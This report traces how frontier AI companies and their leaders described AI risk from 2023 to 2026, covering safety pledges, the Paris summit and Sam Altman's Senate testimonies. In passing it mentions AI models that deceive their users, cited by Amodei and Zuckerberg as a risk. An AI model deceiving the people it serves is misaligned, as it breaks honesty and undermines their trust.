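# How frontier AI developers' public statements about risk changed from 2023 to 2026

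## What AI developers said and pledged in 2023 and 2024

Frontier developers are companies that train some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of the day. Since 2023 their leaders have publicly warned of extreme risks from the technology, meaning mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They have also presented AI as an economic opportunity, a contest with China and a matter of national security. Risk rhetoric here means what a company and its leaders say in public about the harms AI could cause and how to respond to them. It changed a good deal between 2023 and 2026, though more at some companies than at others.

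Five companies are central to this history. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models. Its founders left OpenAI to start it in 2021, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Sundar Pichai runs Google, and Demis Hassabis co-founded its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and ran it in 2023. The two men's public statements have sometimes differed. Meta, which owns Facebook and is led by Mark Zuckerberg, has released several of its models for anyone to download. Elon Musk unveiled the fifth company, xAI, now called SpaceXAI, in July 2023.

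In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that named extinction as a risk of AI. Developers then made voluntary pledges at the White House in July 2023, at Bletchley Park in England that November, and in Seoul in May 2024. By the Paris summit of February 2025 much of the industry was talking about opportunity and competition with China. The emphasis shifted again in 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by mid-July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published similar proposals for regulation within five weeks of one another. The same month 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. On 12 September 2026 Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed a slower pace, which Zuckerberg opposed. The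 four endorsements came within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the extinction statement, titled *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence declares that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", along with other large dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. According to a short preamble, the organisers kept it brief because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. They wanted to open up discussion and make it common knowledge that many experts and public figures shared the concern.

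For hundreds of people to sign it, the one-sentence statement had to leave out most of what they would argue about. It gives no probability, date, or explanation of how AI would cause extinction. It also proposes no law and takes no position on whether anyone should slow AI development. Signatories could agree on every word and still disagree about all of those things, as several later did.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Hassabis and Amodei first among its notable signatories. Many of their senior colleagues also signed, including Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist; Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer; Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer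 scientists, gave the list much of its scientific credibility.

The missing signatures matter as much for what followed. The press release noted that "leaders from Meta have not signed". Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, rejected the idea that AI threatens human existence. Pichai did not sign either, although James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, did. Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer signed, but its chief executive did not. A missing signature may not reflect a lack of concern, however. Musk did not sign, though he had called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and records such remarks by company. Two of xAI's co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, signed.

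The industry was divided from the start. The leaders of three specialised laboratories said they were alarmed, but the heads of the large technology companies mostly did not sign the Center's statement. An account in which AI companies as a whole were alarmed in 2023 and then calmed down would therefore start from a false baseline. Those who signed also did so as individuals. The Center listed them with their job titles and did not ask any company to adopt the statement as policy.

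### From a sentence to pledges

Governments then asked the companies for more concrete commitments, and the harms under discussion changed too. On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden's administration announced promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight of them under the headings of safety, security and trust. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information on risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that anyone who obtains them can use to run the model) and to make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws. They would develop ways to mark AI-generated content, report publicly on what their systems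 can and cannot do, and prioritize research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy. Finally, they promised to build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

Meta did not sign the May statement on extinction risk but did sign the July commitments. This may be because the commitments mention biosecurity, cybersecurity, fraud and discrimination but not extinction, so Meta could sign without conceding anything to the people LeCun was arguing with. Meta could also keep releasing its model weights, since the companies agreed only that weights should be released when the developer intends it and has considered the security risks. All eight commitments were voluntary, and none required a company to withhold a model if its tests went badly.

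Before the Bletchley Park summit in autumn 2023, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI developers to publish their safety policies in nine areas, which the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) set out. The first was "responsible capability scaling", in which a developer writes down in advance which risks it will monitor, whom it will notify if it finds them, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow or pause its work until better safeguards exist. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had all published safety policies by 27 October 2023, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Anthropic had released a capability scaling policy in September.

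The summit, held on 1 and 2 November 2023, produced two texts. Only governments, not companies, endorsed the first, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They also agreed that developers of such models had a particularly strong responsibility for safety.

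The second text, a chair's statement on testing, included companies as participants. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among them, together with the leaders of ten countries and the European Union. China was not in this smaller group. Participants agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. Developers accepted a duty to devise and run safety tests, and governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outside evaluations take place. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to do some of this work. Doubts soon arose about how firmly the companies had committed themselves. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of four major developers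 had yet to give the institute the access they had agreed to.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, went furthest. Sixteen companies joined, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and also Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The text, in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), works in steps:

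1. A company assesses the risks of a frontier model before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless it reduces them, explains how it chose those thresholds, and gives examples.
3. It states which safeguards will keep a model below the thresholds.
4. It continues to develop or release a model only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below them. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can achieve this, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

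Each company also had to publish a safety framework showing how it was doing this. A safety framework is a company's written policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards or a halt. The deadline was the next summit, in France in early 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such documents and mainly had to keep them up to date, while Meta and xAI had to write theirs.

On paper this was a large step, because companies that had never agreed about extinction now all accepted that some models should not exist. The commitments call for "input from trusted actors", including home governments where appropriate, but let each developer make the final choice of its thresholds. They name no one to judge compliance and set no penalty for breaking them. A signatory may change its approach if it explains the change publicly, and may withhold details that are commercially sensitive or would add to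 the risk. Bengio welcomed the agreement in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* and added that regulation would have to accompany it.

The companies had just signed the same text, but their comments in that 2024 press release already differed widely in what they emphasized. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic described a "safety-focused organization" that tests its models extensively. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, used most of his comment to promote Llama 3, the company's latest free model, and the benefits of wide access. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and was speaking as an adviser to xAI, said he hoped the pledges would lay the groundwork for national regulation.

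MLex (2025) reported on 7 February 2025 that four more companies had joined just before the deadline: Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. This brought the total to twenty. In December 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some companies later loosened their frameworks.

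### Four questions for comparing statements

A chief executive's tweet, a Senate hearing and a sixteen-company pledge are hard to compare, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each: what harm the speaker names, how near or likely the speaker makes it sound, what the speaker wants the government to do, and how fast the speaker thinks development should go.

| Text | Harm named | Nearness or likelihood | Role of the state | Speed |
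|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Human extinction | None given | None specified | No position |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Biological and cyber risks, fraud, bias, loss of privacy | None given | Receives information from companies | No position |
| Bletchley testing statement, November 2023 | Risks to national security, safety and society | None given | Sees that outside evaluations take place; builds its own capacity to test | No position |
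| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | "Severe risks", with thresholds for each company to define | None given | Offers input on thresholds | Halt if safeguards cannot keep risk below the company's threshold |

The column on likelihood is empty, so estimates have to come from interviews and speeches, where the answers are often imprecise. According to the Future of Life Institute, Musk told senators in September 2023 that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero", and at a conference in Saudi Arabia in 2024 he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 percent. These answers don't show that his estimate rose, since "goes bad" may cover many outcomes besides killing everyone.

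Positions on what the government should do range from nothing, through disclosure and outside testing, to licensing, under which a developer needs government permission before it trains or releases a model. On pace, wanting to slow down is different from offering to do so. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reported that at Davos in January 2026 Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good and Amodei said he would prefer it, but both insisted that they could not do it alone. By contrast, a company that held to the Seoul text would have to stop at its own threshold whatever its rivals did.

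The questions are separate because a developer can change its answer to one without changing its answer to the others. Altman asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023, but in May 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Yet in November 2025 OpenAI still wrote that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than people) as "potentially catastrophic". Its position on the role of the state had reversed, while its view of the potential harm had hardly changed. Someone who tracked only its position on the state's role would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had stopped worrying. The Future of Life Institute, which records all three remarks, also finds that Altman's tone softened. He wrote in 2025 that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable", which suggests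 that his view of the likelihood of harm did change.

### What leaders say and what they believe

All of this concerns the speakers' stated views. Their actual views are harder to determine and may differ from their statements for several reasons.

The audience may affect how a developer describes risk. In 2023 Altman told a venture-capital podcast that the bad case for AI was "lights out for all of us". The same year, he told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*, an opinion piece in Capital Brief, quotes both remarks as examples of his candour. They could equally show him adjusting his wording to his audience, since he may have held the same belief both times and expressed it more mildly at the hearing.

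Lawyers also influence what companies write about risk. A written warning that a product might kill people can be used as evidence in a lawsuit, which gives a company a reason to tone it down. But a company that wants to sell shares to the public has a reason to disclose risks, because investors can sue over those it failed to mention. Legal advice can therefore strengthen or weaken a document's warnings, and outsiders seldom know which sentences a lawyer added or removed.

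At some companies, leaders spoke about extreme risks more openly than the company did. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss these risks in interviews, while corporate communications rarely mention them and Google's own leadership does not discuss them. The institute also found that xAI's chief executive had a long record of warnings, but that the company had published none. The institute wants tighter limits on AI and grades companies partly on how openly they discuss these dangers, so its judgements of tone deserve some caution, though the quotations are on the public record. Interviews may be closer to what leaders think, but corporate documents are a better guide to what the company will answer for.

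People who suspect that AI developers misstate their views on risk disagree about whether they overstate or understate the danger. Some critics think developers exaggerate their warnings to advertise a powerful product or to achieve regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage. In September 2026, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, wrote in a post quoted by Berkowitz that unless OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down without waiting for the government, their appeals were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt.

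Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month after three years there and at OpenAI, described the reverse. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected responses from current and former staff who agreed with his warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1 percent better chance of survival.

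This is decent evidence that many researchers at these companies are sincerely afraid. It is weaker evidence about the chief executives, because the only source here for their private views is Coxon's account of what he heard. The staff who replied were also self-selected, and colleagues who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to speak up.

Outsiders cannot directly check what someone believes, so it is safer to compare statements the same speaker made to the same kind of audience in different years. Altman's appearances before Congress in 2023 and 2025 come close to this. He argued for government approval in 2023 and warned against it in 2025, and the setting cannot explain the change. By 2025, however, a different party held the White House and his company had much more to lose.

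## The Paris summit of February 2025

The third summit in the series was held at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was also the deadline for the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. Google and OpenAI had emphasized opportunity well before the summit, although commentators often date the industry's shift from danger to opportunity to that week. The tone was very different from that of the earlier summits, but some of the companies' written safety work continued.

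### From safety to action

France called its event the AI Action Summit, whereas Britain had called its Bletchley event the AI Safety Summit. By "action", France mostly meant adoption, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Paris drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, compared with 100 people representing 30 countries at Bletchley. The larger attendance made agreement harder but suited a host looking for investors. On 7 February, the French president's office issued a background note setting out a strategy for attracting AI investment to Europe and developing European AI champions (Élysée, 2025). India co-chaired the summit, and the programme also covered culture, the environment and access to AI in poorer countries.

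Safety was a marginal topic at the Paris summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who had hoped Paris would continue Bletchley's work, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the organisers had cut out discussion of risk almost entirely. Companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city. The first International AI Safety Report, which about a hundred experts had published shortly before, was given a back room. From the opening address on, speakers told delegates that existential risk was science fiction. Ó hÉigeartaigh was clearly disappointed, but CSIS similarly reports that safety had nearly vanished from the official documents, though it remained a lively subject at some of the hundred or so side events.

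The final declaration, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists 58 countries as signatories, including China, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. Its priorities include wider access to AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, and sustainability. Its concrete actions are a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories on work. In the one short paragraph on safety, the signatories commend the two earlier summits, "note" the voluntary commitments made there, and promise further work on transparency and on risks to the integrity of information. The declaration contains nothing close to the governments' agreement at Bletchley that AI could do catastrophic harm.

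The United States and Britain both declined to sign, for what seem to be nearly opposite reasons. The Law Gazette reported that the US gave no official reason. CSIS relays reports that the Americans disliked the text's multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. RUSI cites a Times report that the US had told the organisers to leave out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The signed text mentions the United Nations and the environment but not existential risk. If the Times was right, France met one of the three American conditions, probably the one that was easiest for it to accept.

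Britain objected that the declaration did too little. The minister Twycross (2025) wrote to a fellow peer that July that the government had agreed with much of it, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, said in BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was difficult to tell what in the text the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Several other countries from the Bletchley process also did not sign the Paris declaration, according to RUSI.

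### Vance's speech and the investment pledges

The US vice-president, JD Vance, spoke on the second day. In *Remarks* (Vance, 2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He made four points: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", excessive regulation could kill the industry, American systems would be free of ideological bias, and AI policy would favour workers. He also attacked the European Union's rules on online content and privacy, and warned other governments against partnering with authoritarian states on technology.

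Vance's remarks about incumbents mattered more to the developers in the audience. He argued that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule would serve the public or the incumbent. Altman had asked the Senate for licensing less than two years earlier. The new administration was now telling companies it would treat such requests as attempts at regulatory capture. Vance also said that AI would never replace workers and that industry leaders who talk about it doing so "miss the point". Chief executives who wanted to stay on good terms with Washington had reason to avoid discussing safety regulation or job losses.

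In his speech on the first evening, Macron also announced €109 billion of private investment in France, French and foreign, over the coming years (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). He offered investors 35 sites for data centers and plentiful nuclear electricity, under the slogan "plug, baby, plug". Much of this investment was still only planned. The Daily Sabah reported that the total was said to include €20 billion from the Canadian firm Brookfield and financing from the United Arab Emirates that "could hit" €50 billion. Adjusting for the size of the country, Macron compared the investment with Stargate, the $500 billion American data-center project that OpenAI and its partners had announced in January.

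The next day Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a drive to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe. The EU would contribute €50 billion, and industry and investors had pledged the rest, according to Fortune (2025). The plan included €20 billion for four "gigafactories", computing centers with around 100,000 of the latest chips each (European Commission, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*, 2025). The Commission's initial contribution would come from existing programmes.

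Macron still supported some regulation. He told reporters that having no rules would be dangerous but that Europe could also give itself too many, according to Machine.news' *Academics and industry leaders Paris AI summit wishlists* (2025). He gave his closing address after Vance had left. In it he again favoured less red tape but wanted regulation to secure trust in AI, DW reported.

### What the developers said that week

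In *The AI Action Summit*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, predicted "a golden age of innovation" and said near the end that "the biggest risk could be missing out" (Pichai, 2025). In the prepared text, the next sentence is about generations that worry needlessly over new technology. He said his children had learned maths on smartphones and turned out fine. The speech's passage on risk covers the ordinary dangers of a widely used product, such as factual errors and deepfakes. Pichai does not mention loss of control or mass harm, even to dismiss them.

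Amodei's statement, published on Anthropic's website, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He expected AI systems comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. The first of his three demands was that democracies lead in AI, so that authoritarian countries can't use it for "global military dominance". The second concerned the security risks of AI, and the third concerned disruption of the labour market. The statement is usually quoted for its caution, and Amodei did warn of extreme risks, including weapons misuse and models that deceive their users. But he combined these warnings with a call to compete with China, and he didn't ask anyone to develop AI more slowly. He was blunter on the *Hard Fork* podcast, where he said, "I think at that conference, some people are going to look like fools" (transcribed by the blogger Manton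 Reece, 2025).

In a post of 7 February, OpenAI (2025) looked forward to discussing how AI "can drive economic growth" and promised an economic blueprint for Europe before turning to safety. The next day, Altman published an opinion piece in the French newspaper *Le Monde*. "If we want growth, jobs and progress, we must allow innovators to innovate," he wrote, in Machine.news' English version. He also placed AI at the center of an "existential challenge" for the European Union, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of Paris AI Summit... Sam Altman Criticizes European AI Regulations*. In 2023, OpenAI had used the same adjective for risks to humanity, writing that it would proceed as if the risks of AI were "existential", as the Future of Life Institute records.

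Altman still discussed safety. In a blog post just before the summit, quoted in Kowatek's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits that AI’s benefits may not be widely distributed*, he presented it as one side of a trade-off with "individual empowerment" and expected developers to give people more control over the technology than before. In Paris he said the summit felt like "very different energy" from Bletchley and Seoul, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). After Vance's speech he told an audience that the vice-president had "said a lot of things that I really liked", Fox News (2025) reported. His example was the scale of the economic opportunity, so it is unclear whether he also liked the line about hand-wringing.

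Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, told Axios on stage that he wanted Europe and the world to "actually adopt the technology faster". Mistral stood to benefit, since Macron was urging European companies to buy European and had just announced an agreement between Mistral and the carmakers Peugeot and Citroën.

Hassabis's position is less clear. He was in Paris and appeared at an event in Google's offices there on the Sunday before the summit, according to News Central. Pichai's speech presented him as a Nobel prize winner who deserved a round of applause, and didn't mention that he had signed the extinction statement. The best guide to Meta's view is its leaders' standing position, which was already compatible with a summit on opportunity. Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that the company focused more on "the types of risks that we see today" and had called deception by AI models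 a longer-term, theoretical risk, as the Future of Life Institute notes.

The four questions that separate the pledges of 2023 and 2024 also separate the fullest statements from Paris:

| Speaker | Harm named | Nearness or likelihood | Role of the state | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pichai, Google | Errors, deepfakes, effects on work, energy demand, unequal access | None given | Use existing laws, fill the gaps, align rules across countries, invest | Faster adoption |
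| Amodei, Anthropic | Military dominance by autocracies, weapons misuse, loss of control, labour disruption | Very powerful AI possibly by 2026 or 2027 | Enforce openness about safety plans, measure risks, govern the chip supply chain | Governments should act faster; no position on slowing AI |
| OpenAI, 7 February post | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, autonomous AI | None given | Seize the economic opportunity; its institutes test models | No position |

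OpenAI's row makes the company seem more alarmed than Altman sounded. The post opens with a message about growth, and the harms listed in the row come from the second half, where the company accounts for its voluntary commitments.

### The frameworks promised at Seoul

That second half illustrates how written safety work continued despite a different public message. In it, OpenAI described its Preparedness Framework, published after Bletchley, which tracks four kinds of dangerous capability and grades each from low to critical. OpenAI promised a revised version later in 2025. It also listed the safety reports it had issued for five models since Seoul, and said that the American and British safety institutes had tested two of its models. OpenAI also claimed in the post to be a signatory to the Bletchley Declaration, though only governments had endorsed it.

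It is unclear exactly how many companies met the deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety frameworks. Google DeepMind updated its own in the month of the summit, according to the Future of Life Institute. CSIS says that "many" of the other Seoul signatories had complied but doesn't name them. Amodei's statement welcomed commitments from over 16 companies to follow safety plans, but a company could make that commitment without having published a plan. METR counted twelve frameworks in December 2025. Unless it missed some or a company had withdrawn one, at most twelve companies met the deadline, and at least eight of the twenty signatories had no framework at the deadline or ten months later.

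CSIS reports that none of the companies with frameworks presented them at the official event, and that they used the stage to talk about innovation and show new products. A company that only wanted to look responsible would have welcomed the publicity. The frameworks appeared anyway, for an audience in hotel meeting rooms. This suggests that safety staff at some companies were continuing their work while executives focused on other messages, though it isn't evidence of how good the frameworks were.

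### Opportunity language before Paris

Google's tone was much the same before the Paris summit as it was there, so Paris was not a turning point for the company. On 28 November 2023, less than four weeks after Bletchley, its president of global affairs told a business audience in Europe that "the biggest risk may be missing out on AI's potential" (Walker, 2023, *Seizing the AI opportunity in Europe*). Walker also spoke of a race to harness AI and of Europe's competitiveness. In September 2024, Pichai presented the United Nations with a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" (*UN Summit of the Future*). Pichai's remark in Paris, almost fifteen months after Walker's, was nearly the same sentence, but it reached a larger audience and has come to represent the change of tone in 2025.

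OpenAI also used the language of competition before the summit. In a July 2024 piece reported by Fortune (2024), before the American election, Altman argued that "democratic AI has a lead over authoritarian AI" and that the US should protect that lead with far more data centers and power plants and a policy on AI exports. He still wanted an international body to set norms and mentioned minimizing risks. In Paris, he added pressure on Europe to loosen its rules and public praise for an administration that had just mocked concern about safety.

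There is a better case that governments set the agenda and companies adapted to it. France chose the summit's name and programme well before the speeches, and OpenAI's post refers to "the summit's wider focus on opportunities and innovation" as something the company was joining. OpenAI executives told Axios that government leaders were privately more interested in getting data centers built than in discussing safety. That account suits a company that sells AI and was planning data centers, but it matches what Macron and von der Leyen said in public. Influence also ran from companies to governments, since Altman was using *Le Monde* to press European governments for lighter regulation before the summit began.

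The agenda also did not determine what a developer could say. Anthropic published its criticism even though it faced the same hosts and the same American administration as OpenAI and Google, and sold a similar product.

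## OpenAI: from licensing to competition and back to mandatory rules

Three months after praising Vance's speech in Paris, Altman argued in the US Senate against the kind of government approval he had proposed there in 2023. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules. Its 2026 plan for a federal law would have the government test the most capable models before release, but unlike the 2023 proposal, it would not let the government stop a company from releasing them.

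### Licences and inspections in 2023

The earliest of the main texts from 2023 is OpenAI's February essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which OpenAI loosely means a system that can handle complex problems at human level in many fields. OpenAI thought it important that developers like itself submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. The essay also discussed speed, three years before the rest of the industry did. OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition to very capable AI would be easier to make safe than a sudden one, and that developers would probably need to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures". It promised to proceed as if the risks were "existential", and within a few lines it also said that more use of AI would generally do good and that it wanted to promote such use.

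In May 2023, Altman recommended to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that the government consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities" (Altman, 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). Companies would have to test such models internally and with outsiders before release, and publish the results. A broad range of experts would keep the standards up to date. Altman also wanted policymakers to look at how licensing could work globally, perhaps with intergovernmental oversight.

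This was softer than its later reputation suggests. Altman left open the choice between a licence and registration, which might require a developer only to tell the government what it is building. He was firmer when he spoke. Quartz reported that he called for a new agency to license large models, with safety standards and audits. Peter Wildeford, who heads policy at the AI Policy Network, recalls in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that Altman suggested the agency could "take that license away".

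The strongest proposal came on 22 May in the blog post *Governance of superintelligence*. Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, to oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*, this authority could "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards" and restrict how widely a developer deploys a model.

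The written testimony is much less alarming than the blog post. Most of it describes what customers do with ChatGPT and how OpenAI makes its products safer. Altman discussed false information, abusive content and its effects on children, disinformation, cyberattacks and lost jobs. He came closest to discussing extreme risk when he promised tests for capabilities that could be "significantly destabilizing for public safety and national security". He did not mention extinction, although he signed the extinction statement later the same month. He also told the senators that the benefits of OpenAI's tools "vastly outweigh the risks". Because the 2023 testimony was already partly promotional, it differs less from the 2025 testimony than people may remember.

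### The Senate hearing of May 2025

Altman testified again on 8 May 2025, this time at a Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The other witnesses came from the chipmaker AMD, the data-center company CoreWeave and Microsoft. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, opened by crediting America's success on the internet to light regulation and blaming Europe's rules for its weak technology industry. Axios reported in *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) that the mood in Congress had shifted dramatically towards little or no regulation.

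Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, told the committee that OpenAI was now confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office. He said the future could be "almost unimaginably bright", but only if an American-led version of AI, built on democratic values, prevailed over an authoritarian one. "Infrastructure is destiny," he wrote, and the country needed a lot more of it. He promoted the Stargate data-center project and a new program, OpenAI for Countries, under which OpenAI would help other governments build data centers in exchange for investment in Stargate. His three sentences on risk said that AGI would not reach its full potential unless it was safe, that its capabilities would create "new risk areas", and that OpenAI therefore tested its models relentlessly and led the industry in transparency. He did not ask for any safety law.

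When Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America followed the European Union and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI", Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Lima-Strong's summary says Altman rejected proposals to require developers to vet their systems before release. That goes further than the exchange, because Cruz had asked about government permission, and a law can require a company to test a model without requiring it to wait for approval.

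Altman gave a commercial reason for his answer. He said that AI systems depend on computing power, algorithms and data, and that if American rules held companies back on any of these, people would switch to a better product from somewhere else. He later gave the example of an OpenAI in-joke about launching great new features that were "not available in the EU", because of the long process a model had to go through there first. He expected users in such places to go without some models that were quite safe.

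Altman's other answers were more moderate. When the Democratic senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, he said no and added that "some policy is good". He agreed with Amy Klobuchar, another Democrat, that regulation should depend on how risky an application is. He told a third senator that there would of course be rules and that AI needed "some guardrails". According to Lima-Strong's transcript, he also raised an unprompted concern about the growing number of people who rely on AI for emotional support.

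In one exchange, Altman went further against regulation than the other witnesses. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked each of them whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government body, needed to set standards for AI. The other three said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." All four had heard the same opening speech and faced the same chairman, so the setting can't explain the difference. But AMD's chief executive and Microsoft's president both said they agreed with him on prior approval.

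### Counting words in the two testimonies

The table below roughly compares how often Altman used certain terms in his written testimonies of 2023 (about 4,400 words, excluding notes) and 2025 (about 1,300 words). The counts include headings and treat singular and plural as one term. The last column shows how many times each term would appear in the 2025 text if he had used it at the same rate as in 2023.

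| Term | Uses in 2023 | Per 1,000 words | Uses in 2025 | Per 1,000 words | Expected in 2025 at the 2023 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 31 | 7.0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Risk | 10 | 2.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Regulation | 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leadership | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.5 | Fewer than 1 |
| Democratic | 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 3.1 | Fewer than 1 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the drop in "safety" is large enough to mean much. At the 2023 rate, a 1,300-word text would contain the word about nine times, but Altman did not use it in 2025, though he did write "safe". The fall in "regulation" from four to zero could easily be chance, since the shorter text would be expected to contain it only once. In one of the two uses of "leadership" in 2025, Altman thanks the senators for theirs. "China" appears in neither document, even though competition with China was the theme of the second hearing. Altman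 instead referred to an "authoritarian" version of AI and used "democratic" four times to describe the alternative, so counting "China" would miss the change.

Only five of the 31 uses of "safety" in the 2023 testimony come from the section on working with governments, where Altman made his policy proposals. Most of the others describe OpenAI's own products and methods, such as its moderation tools and its protections for children. The second testimony uses the word less mainly because it leaves out a long account of how a company makes a chatbot safe. That omission is some evidence of a change in emphasis, but weak evidence that Altman had become less worried about extreme risk, which he had hardly mentioned in the first testimony either.

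The hearings' different subjects probably explain most of what Altman added in 2025, but less of what he left out. The 2023 subcommittee dealt with privacy, technology and the law, while the 2025 committee asked how to win the AI race, a question that invites testimony about data centers and American leadership. But OpenAI wrote the testimony itself, and included robotics, state employees in Pennsylvania and the computer Altman's parents bought him when he was eight. It could easily have added a paragraph asking for tests of the most powerful models. The committee's Democrats would have welcomed that, but it would have annoyed the chairman, who said in his opening remarks that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such ideas.

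### Did Altman reverse himself?

Soon after the hearing, Wildeford wrote that Altman had proposed a licensing agency under Biden but "switched his earlier position" under Trump, when the discussion had moved from restraining AI to building it out. Lima-Strong also described a notable shift in posture. Fortune (2025) contrasted the 2023 proposal for an agency to license and audit models with the new testimony, but added, in fairness, that this hearing was all about geopolitical stakes.

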